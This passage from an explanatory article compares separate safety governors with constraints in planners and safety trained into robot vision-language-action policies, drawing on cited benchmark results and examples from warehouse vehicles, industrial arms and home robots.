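J_r is the expected total reward for doing the task, J_c is the expected total safety cost, such as the number of collisions, and d is the budget for that cost. Because the budget applies to the average, if each collision costs 1 and d is 0.01, a policy that hits something in one run out of 100 is within budget, however serious the collision. Oh and colleagues object to such budgets when a failure could be catastrophic, and instead require a failure probability of zero.

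*ShieldVLA* (2026) brings training closer to what a governor does. A network learns to estimate from camera images which states are still safe. The policy learns to pursue its task in those states and to recover near their boundary. This cut the accumulated safety cost by an average of 57% across five benchmarks, though much of it remained.

### A smaller thing to verify

Hobbs and colleagues expect a governor to be simpler to verify than the planner because the governor doesn't have to judge whether the robot is doing its task well. The speed limit for the ceiling-mounted arm, for example, is a single formula, while OpenVLA, a widely used vision-language-action model, has 7 billion parameters.

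The formula is only part of a governor, though. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe AEGIS, a barrier governor for vision-language-action models, which works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the single most critical obstacle.
2. A detection network finds that object in the picture.
3. Depth cameras measure points on its surface, and software discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre as likely errors.
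4. The governor draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points and uses a barrier condition to keep the gripper out of it.

Only the last step has a proof, and the proof assumes that the ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle. Discarding a fifth of the points could leave the handle of a pan outside it. A second obstacle has no ellipsoid, and the proof covers the gripper but not the rest of the arm. Engineers can verify only a small part of the system, and most of the likely failures are in the networks that supply data to that part.

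In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) measured how good a governor's information has to be. The governor simulated the policy's proposed action. If the action broke a rule, the governor simulated 15 alternatives from the same policy and chose the one with the fewest violations. If none was safe, it also tried lifting the gripper. The governor raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight pairings of policy and benchmark when it could test actions in an exact copy of the simulated world.

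Bolla then added errors to the object positions that the governor received. A median error of about 3 millimetres removed 70% of the gain on one benchmark and 34% on another. These tests counted pushing an object by 5 millimetres as a violation, so a rule about staying half a metre from a person would tolerate much larger errors. A camera-based estimator with a median error of 0.56 millimetres removed more of the gain than random errors with a similar median, because it occasionally made much larger errors.

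Learned substitutes for the exact simulator did worse. They could usually distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones, but were barely better than chance at identifying which of the 16 actions was safe. A governor built on such a model might detect the need to intervene but fail to choose a safe action. A prepared backup manoeuvre reduces this problem. When Bolla's governor skipped the alternatives and tried only the lifting motions, it kept most of its gain with π0.5, although it still needed the exact simulator to check them.

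### A guarantee that does not depend on the planner

The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, is an example of a governor working with unknown planners. People anywhere can submit a program, which then controls a group of small wheeled robots in an arena measuring 12 by 14 feet. The operators cannot check every program by hand, so a barrier governor keeps the robots from colliding whatever the program commands. The governor has detailed information about everything except the program, because the robots are simple, the arena never changes and a motion-capture system tracks every position.

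Outside a laboratory, designers often want to let the governor use information from the planner. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a governor that uses the planner's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the picture matter most to its next action. From these, the governor infers which object the robot is reaching for, and it treats everything else it tracks as an obstacle. It keeps up with the planner at 20 commands a second, and when obstacles moved, it did better than earlier methods that fixed the list of obstacles in advance. But if the planner reaches for the wrong object, the governor will probably fail to treat that object as an obstacle.

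### Changing the planner without repeating the proof

A proof about the governor still holds when the planner changes, which saves a great deal of testing. Suppose a company updates the planner on 500 warehouse vehicles that each run 16 hours a day. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. The fleet would have to drive three million hours without a dangerous failure to show, by driving alone and at 95% confidence, that the new planner meets that limit. That would take just over a year, and the company would probably have released several more updates by then.

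Oh and colleagues point out that one governor can serve any number of planners as long as the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. The robot's performance may still change, because interventions disturb some learned policies more than others. When Hu and colleagues added the AEGIS governor to π0.5, obstacle avoidance improved by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%. In *SafeDojo*'s tests, described below, AEGIS cut a different model's task success from 52% to 32%. A new planner therefore needs a new performance test, even if the safety proof still holds.

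### When a governor is the wrong answer

Hobbs and colleagues see little use for a governor where a simple controller would do, or on a system that is critical to neither safety nor the mission, where it may be a needless complication.

Even a worthwhile governor doesn't replace confidence in the planner, because only the planner can prevent hazards missing from the governor's list. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish safety, which is freedom from harm, from reliability, which is freedom from errors and failures. A governor provides only safety. A delivery robot with an excellent governor and a poor planner may repeatedly stop before hitting the same shelf and never complete its delivery.

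### The argument that separate guardrails are necessary

In their February 2026 position paper on modular guardrails, Kim and colleagues distinguish action safety, decision safety and human-centred safety. The last concerns whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. They argue that no mechanism can cover all three if it sits entirely inside the planner or works at only one level of the robot's software.

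Kim and colleagues argue against relying on the planner alone. Training can make a model's typical behaviour much safer, but serious accidents are rare in training data, and homes and streets keep producing situations the data did not cover. When the model fails in one of them, nothing checks its decision before it reaches the motors. They therefore want a layer that the planner cannot bypass and that engineers can verify and update separately.

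They also reject a governor that checks only motion, because it cannot recognise a harmful plan. Their design has a decision gate for plans and an action gate for motor commands. They want the guardrail to share no parameters or training objectives with the planner, and to share as little training data as possible. They concede that this separation is hard when both use large models, since models from different companies may have been trained on the same data and make the same mistakes.

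Separate gates can also interfere with each other. In the paper's main example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects near children would reject the plan, leaving the robot standing there with the pan. Kim and colleagues propose that the monitoring software instead turn the danger into a keep-clear zone that the action gate can enforce, with a radius of 1.0 metre for a hot object and 0.3 metres for an ordinary one. If the action gate can maintain that distance, the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere further from the child.

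The paper reports no experiments. Its case against relying on the planner alone is strong if the aim is to guarantee safety, because a trained policy cannot do that. The case is weaker if the aim is to reduce injuries, since a planner that rarely proposes anything dangerous might prevent more accidents than a governor with a short list of rules. Engineers would have to measure both on a given robot to know which is better.

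### What the planner can do better

A planner has the robot's destination, so it can choose a clear route before a governor would need to intervene. It can also take the task into account. Hu and colleagues warn that a simple barrier governor may treat the object the robot has to pick up as an obstacle, which is why AEGIS needs a vision-language model. A planner that accounts for a constraint can also approach it smoothly, whereas one that doesn't account for the governor may keep proposing the same unsafe action and cause chatter.

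*SafeDojo* (2026) tested several of these approaches on the same tasks. It trains a policy inside a video model that predicts what the cameras would see after each action. One network scores progress on the task, and another estimates the chance of touching an obstacle. The penalty for contact rises whenever the average estimate exceeds a set limit. All the methods in the next table started from the same vision-language-action model, fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. The figures are averages over 16 simulated tasks.

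| Method | No collision, familiar layouts | Task finished, familiar layouts | No collision, new layouts | Task finished, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 63.9% | 52.1% | 70.6% | 52.1% |
| AEGIS, a separate governor | 81.5% | 32.4% | 88.5% | 33.1% |
| SafeVLA, trained safety | 71.3% | 54.3% | 75.9% | 56.5% |
| SafeDojo, trained safety | 72.8% | 64.5% | 73.8% | 57.0% |

The trained policies finished far more tasks, but the governor prevented more collisions. The governor raised the share of collision-free runs by about 18 percentage points on both the obstacle layouts used in training and new ones, while SafeDojo's improvement fell from 9 points on the training layouts to 3 on the new ones. On one task, the governor avoided every collision but finished none of its runs. Some of its advantage comes from such unfinished runs, since an arm that never reaches the object has fewer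 chances to hit something.

On a real arm, SafeDojo finished 70% of its runs without touching the obstacle, compared with 16% for AEGIS, over 50 runs each. The team that developed SafeDojo ran these tests, and English and colleagues got quite different results with AEGIS. In their tests with π0.5 on one group of eight simulated scenarios, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free runs from 23% to 75% and the share of finished tasks from 54% to 80%.

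Their own method, which applies constraints while generating actions, reached 84% and 86%. It took about 50% more steps, and some of its averages exceeded 300 steps, the apparent cutoff for the unmodified model's runs. Extra time may therefore account for some of its success.

None of these methods came close to eliminating collisions. *SafeDojo* recommends adding runtime monitoring and human oversight before using such a policy in the real world.

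### A speed limiter against constraints in the controller

Parma and colleagues compared safety rules inside and outside a controller on an industrial task. Their ceiling-mounted arm, a UR10e, moved objects between fixed points for 15,000 simulated seconds beside a recorded person. They tested three arrangements:

- **Speed limiter:** a separate module calculates the highest safe speed from the usual separation formula and slows the arm along its path.
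- **Barrier controller:** a barrier condition corrects the arm's acceleration and may push it off its path.
- **Corridor controller:** the same barrier condition is part of an optimisation that also chooses the arm's pace, and the arm must stay in a corridor around its path.

| Arrangement | Laps completed | Path points reached | Mean speed factor | Mean path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limiter | 41 | 100% | 0.15 | – |
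| Barrier controller | 994 | 62.9% | – | 38.4 mm |
| Corridor controller | 789 | 92.9% | 0.81 | 14.3 mm |

A speed factor of 1 means the arm moves at its planned pace. The barrier controller was the fastest, but it missed more than a third of its path points and swung into the person's workspace. The corridor controller completed a fifth fewer laps than the barrier controller, but its mean path error was 63% lower. On the real arm, its mean error was 11.3 millimetres, compared with 23.2 for the barrier controller. Parma and colleagues report lap counts only for the simulation.

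The gap between 41 laps and 789 is weak evidence for putting the rule inside the controller, because the test changed several things at once. The limiter could only slow the arm, while the other two controllers could also steer it away from the person. The limiter also assumed the person kept walking at a constant speed, while the others used an estimate of the person's acceleration. The barrier controller, which completed the most laps, is also close to a separate governor, since it corrects another controller's commands as little as possible.

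SARA shield, a separate governor that also keeps an arm on its planned path, completed 59% of the planned motion even under its older rule of stopping before any contact. The tasks and the people's movements were different, so that figure is not directly comparable with the speed factors, but it suggests that a rule outside the controller can slow the arm much less than it did here.

The limiter's lap count is also hard to reconcile with its speed factor. Judging by the corridor controller's figures, a lap at full speed takes about 15 seconds. At a mean speed factor of 0.15, the limiter should have completed nearly 150 laps, but it completed only 41, and Parma and colleagues don't explain the difference.

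The corridor controller did not always maintain the required margin on the real arm. When the person approached quickly, the arm sometimes could not reverse fast enough and was still moving towards them after the predicted gap had fallen below the minimum. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin, which would lose some of the speed gained. The optimisation also missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about 30 times in 15,000 seconds, and the arm then repeated its previous command. Anyone certifying this controller would have to show that such a repeat is safe, which is unnecessary for the limiter because its formula needs no solver.

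### Comparing the options

| | Constraints in the optimisation | Safety trained into a policy | Separate governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | High, if the solver keeps up | High in *SafeDojo*'s tests | Depends on the planner and on what the governor may change |
| Verification | The whole optimiser, including what happens when it finds no answer | Mostly statistical testing | The governor, its inputs and its backup |
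| Unforeseen hazards | Missed if no constraint covers them | Sometimes avoided, with no guarantee | Missed if no constraint covers them |
| Planner updates | Check the changed optimiser again | Test safety again | Keep the proof, but test performance again |
| Accountability | Engineers can inspect the constraints | A failure is hard to trace to a cause | A log can show what each part proposed and did |

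Combining the two approaches can preserve the planner's throughput and the governor's proof if the governor rarely has to act. The warehouse vehicle needs 0.95 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second. If its planner starts to slow down when the clearance falls below 1.2 metres, the governor intervenes only when the planner makes a mistake. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Thea, a system that gives the robot's language model the measured clearance in four directions before the model makes a decision. Before the robot moves, Thea takes a new reading and shortens or blocks any movement that no longer fits. Thea does not yet deal with force limits or people nearby.

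A site owner can also change a rule more easily when it is in a separate governor. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* notes that a governor can enforce rules specific to one deployment independently of the policy. A hospital could bar a delivery robot from one corridor without asking the manufacturer to retrain the policy.

Separating the governor from the planner also helps investigators, if the robot records both the proposed and the executed action. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhyAgentOS*, treat the learned policy as a replaceable part and check its output before it reaches the robot, partly so that engineers can trace a failure to the policy, the software around it or the robot. But if different companies supply the planner and the governor, each may blame the other. Hobbs and colleagues describe assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component comes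 with a guarantee that holds under stated conditions. The scanner's supplier might guarantee that it detects any leg within a tenth of a second, and the governor's supplier might guarantee that the vehicle stops in time if the scanner and brakes perform as specified. After an accident, investigators can check which guarantee failed.

### A caged arm, a warehouse vehicle and a home robot

A fence keeps people away from a caged arm, and a switch on the gate stops the arm when somebody opens it. If the arm repeats a fixed program, engineers can check the whole program before it runs, so by Hobbs and colleagues' advice it does not need a governor that checks every action. A learned planner would make the arm's movements less predictable, but while the cage is closed, its mistakes would mainly put equipment at risk. Constraints in the planner and fixed limits on each joint are probably enough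 to manage that risk. The gate switch has to remain separate in either case. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that such interlocks keep working even if the model or the network fails.

The case for a separate governor is strongest for a warehouse vehicle. People walk through the aisles, the planner changes often, and the most important hazard is a collision, which a short list of rules can describe. Stopping is usually safe, so the backup action can simply be to stop. The governor can get its data from a safety-rated scanner instead of the planner's map. The planner should plan within the governor's limits, because a fleet that relied on vetoes alone would spend much of its time braking. Engineers can then update the planner as often as they like, if they test how often each new version triggers the governor.

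A home robot needs both a separate governor and safety inside the planner, and there is less evidence that either works well enough. Suppose that in a year its planner proposes 100 harmful actions. In 60 of them the robot would hit somebody or press too hard. The other 40 are harmful because of what they mean in context, such as handing a knife to a child. A governor that covers only distance, speed and force, and stops 99% of the first group, leaves about 41 harmful actions. Improving it to 99.9% would prevent less than one more. Training the planner to propose half as many harmful actions of each kind would instead prevent about 20.

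A gate that checks plans could catch some of the remaining unsafe actions, but it may share the planner's misunderstandings. The planner therefore has to provide most of the protection against misunderstandings, while a separate governor keeps the arm slow and gentle enough that fewer of them cause serious injury. Neither makes a knife safe in the hands of someone who shouldn't have it, so it would be sensible not to have home robots do some tasks until planners are much more reliable.
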